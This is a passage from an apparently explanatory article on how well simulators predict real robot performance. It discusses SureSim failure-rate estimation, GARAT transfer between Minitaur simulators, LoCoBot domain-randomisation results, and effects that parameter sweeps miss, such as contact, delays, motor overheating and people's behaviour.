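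The evidence for changes in physics is more limited. Li and colleagues varied the simulated can's mass, the gripper's friction and the friction in a cabinet's joints. Individual success rates changed by up to 15 per cent, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. Errors in the arm's stiffness and damping mattered more, raising the MMRV for picking up a can from 0.031 to as much as 0.100. These experiments show how accurate a simulator needs to be, but not whether a policy that tolerates a heavy can in simulation also tolerates one in reality, because only the simulated can was changed.

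Appearance matters a great deal for camera-based policies. Chen and colleagues found that one such policy handled changed gravity much better than blurred images. But most dynamics benchmarks give policies exact numbers instead of images, so success at predicting visual weaknesses supports those benchmarks only indirectly.

### Estimating a failure rate

If a high correlation can't provide a failure rate, a combination of simulated and real trials can. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes a method called SureSim, which runs a policy many times in simulation and repeats a small number of those trials on the robot. In its simplest form, this kind of estimate is

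real success rate ≈ average of all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated trials. The experimenter runs 50 trials both in simulation and on the robot, and the policy succeeds 42 times in simulation and 32 times on the robot. The simulator overstates the success rate by 20 points on those trials, so the estimate of the real success rate is 60 per cent. The extra simulated trials help only if the policy tends to succeed and fail on the same trials in simulation as on the robot. SureSim reduced the number of hardware tests needed for a given precision by more than 20 to 25 per cent, which is useful, but most of those tests are still necessary.

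The estimate also applies only to the objects and starting positions tested. Showing that accidents are rare would still take very many trials.

### A second simulator as a stand-in for reality

Real-world trials are slow, so some researchers test policies in a more accurate simulator instead. *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* (Desai, Karnan and colleagues, 2020) did this for Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two available simulators. The target environment was the simulator that engineers had carefully matched to the real robot, and the source was the cruder one.

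The GARAT method first runs a policy in the target environment and records what happens. It then trains a second policy to alter each action before the source simulator carries it out, so that the results resemble those in the target. If the target's motors are weaker, for example, this second policy might learn to reduce each command. GARAT also trains a classifier to distinguish the altered source from the target, and rewards the second policy when the classifier mistakes the altered source for the target. Finally, it retrains the robot's own policy in the altered source.

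With 1,000 transitions from the accurate simulator, GARAT reached more than 80 per cent of the best performance there. An earlier method, GAT, reached at most 50 per cent with ten times as much data. Desai and colleagues could measure the best performance only because the target was a simulator, where they could train a comparison policy with millions of steps. Training for that many steps on a physical robot would be impractical.

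Testing across two separately built simulators is more realistic than doubling gravity, which Desai and colleagues also tried with a simulated ant. The simulators differ in many ways at once, and the researchers did not choose those differences. But both simulators can omit the same thing, such as the effect of heat on the motors, and a policy could pass the test and still fail on the robot. Desai and colleagues warn that an adjusted simulator may create false confidence, because it remains inaccurate in situations that the target data didn't cover.

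### Real robots trained with random dynamics

There is evidence that policies trained with random dynamics can transfer to physical robots. Kadian and colleagues cite a 2018 project in which Jie Tan and colleagues used domain randomisation to train a four-legged robot to walk in simulation, and the policies proved robust on the physical robot. The project also produced the accurate Minitaur simulator, and Chen and colleagues credit it with modelling the motors and delays, so random parameters were only part of the method. The box-pushing robot arm of Iannotta and colleagues is another example of transfer.

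Six of the nine models tested on the LoCoBot robot were trained with random errors in every movement, drawn from measurements of how far the robot actually moves and turns when commanded. This is not quite domain randomisation, because the errors change at every step instead of every episode. The table shows each model's SPL over 45 runs on the real robot.

| What the model receives | No errors, sliding allowed | Half-size errors, no sliding | Full-size errors, no sliding |
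|---|---|---|---|
| Depth readings | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour images | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The best model on the real robot had trained with full-size errors. With every kind of input, models trained with full-size errors did better than those trained with half-size errors. All nine models had trained entirely in simulation, with no prior exposure to the room, so their successes on the robot were zero-shot transfer.

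With colour images, the model trained without random errors did best by a wide margin, so the table does not show that the errors were necessary. The models trained without errors were also trained with sliding, so two things changed at once. Each model apparently had one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### What parameter sweeps leave out

A parameter sweep changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but keeps the equations the same. Cart-pole's equation has no friction in the joint that holds the pole, so a leaning pole always begins to fall if the cart is still and nothing pushes it, whatever the pole's length or mass. A rusty joint might hold the pole in place. Testing every length and mass would therefore not show how a policy handles a joint that sticks and then suddenly gives way.

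Contact is the most common example. According to Zhou and colleagues, contacts, collisions and friction are hard to simulate accurately, and soft materials such as cloth are harder still. Changing a friction coefficient tests a policy with more or less friction, but it doesn't change the simplified rule for what happens when two surfaces meet, and the wall-sliding flaw was an error in such a rule.

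Delays are also hard to measure on a real machine, and many sweeps omit them, even though they seriously reduced the hopping robot's performance in RobustRLlib.

Robots can change during a test. Zhou and colleagues tested one policy on a real drawer 450 times over about 11 hours. Its success rate stayed within about 10 points for the first 350 trials, then fell after roughly eight hours, apparently because the motors had overheated. They now let the robot rest for 20 minutes every six hours, which keeps the test consistent but also removes an effect that a factory robot might face daily. When a hard contact makes a motor fail, their system repeats the trial and excludes the failed one from the results. This is fair for comparing policies, but the resulting success rate would be higher than what someone operating the robot would see.

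Simulators may also give the robot information that it wouldn't have in the real world. LoCoBot's simulator reported its exact position. On the real robot, position estimates from its wheels and motion sensors were wrong by 40 centimetres on average, and success required stopping within 20 centimetres of the goal. Kadian and colleagues had to add a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres. They also replaced 10-degree turns with 30-degree ones, because frequent stopping and turning made the position estimates less accurate.

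People are perhaps the hardest thing to represent. The off-switch environment of Leike and colleagues represents a warehouse where the robot must sometimes stop to avoid hitting workers, but it contains no workers. A worker who sees a robot coming may step aside, stop and wait, or grow used to it and walk closer next time. The next state then depends on what that person has learned about the robot, which varying masses or friction values can't capture. A new policy can also change how people behave around the robot, so records of people walking past it under the old policy may not predict their behavior under the new one.
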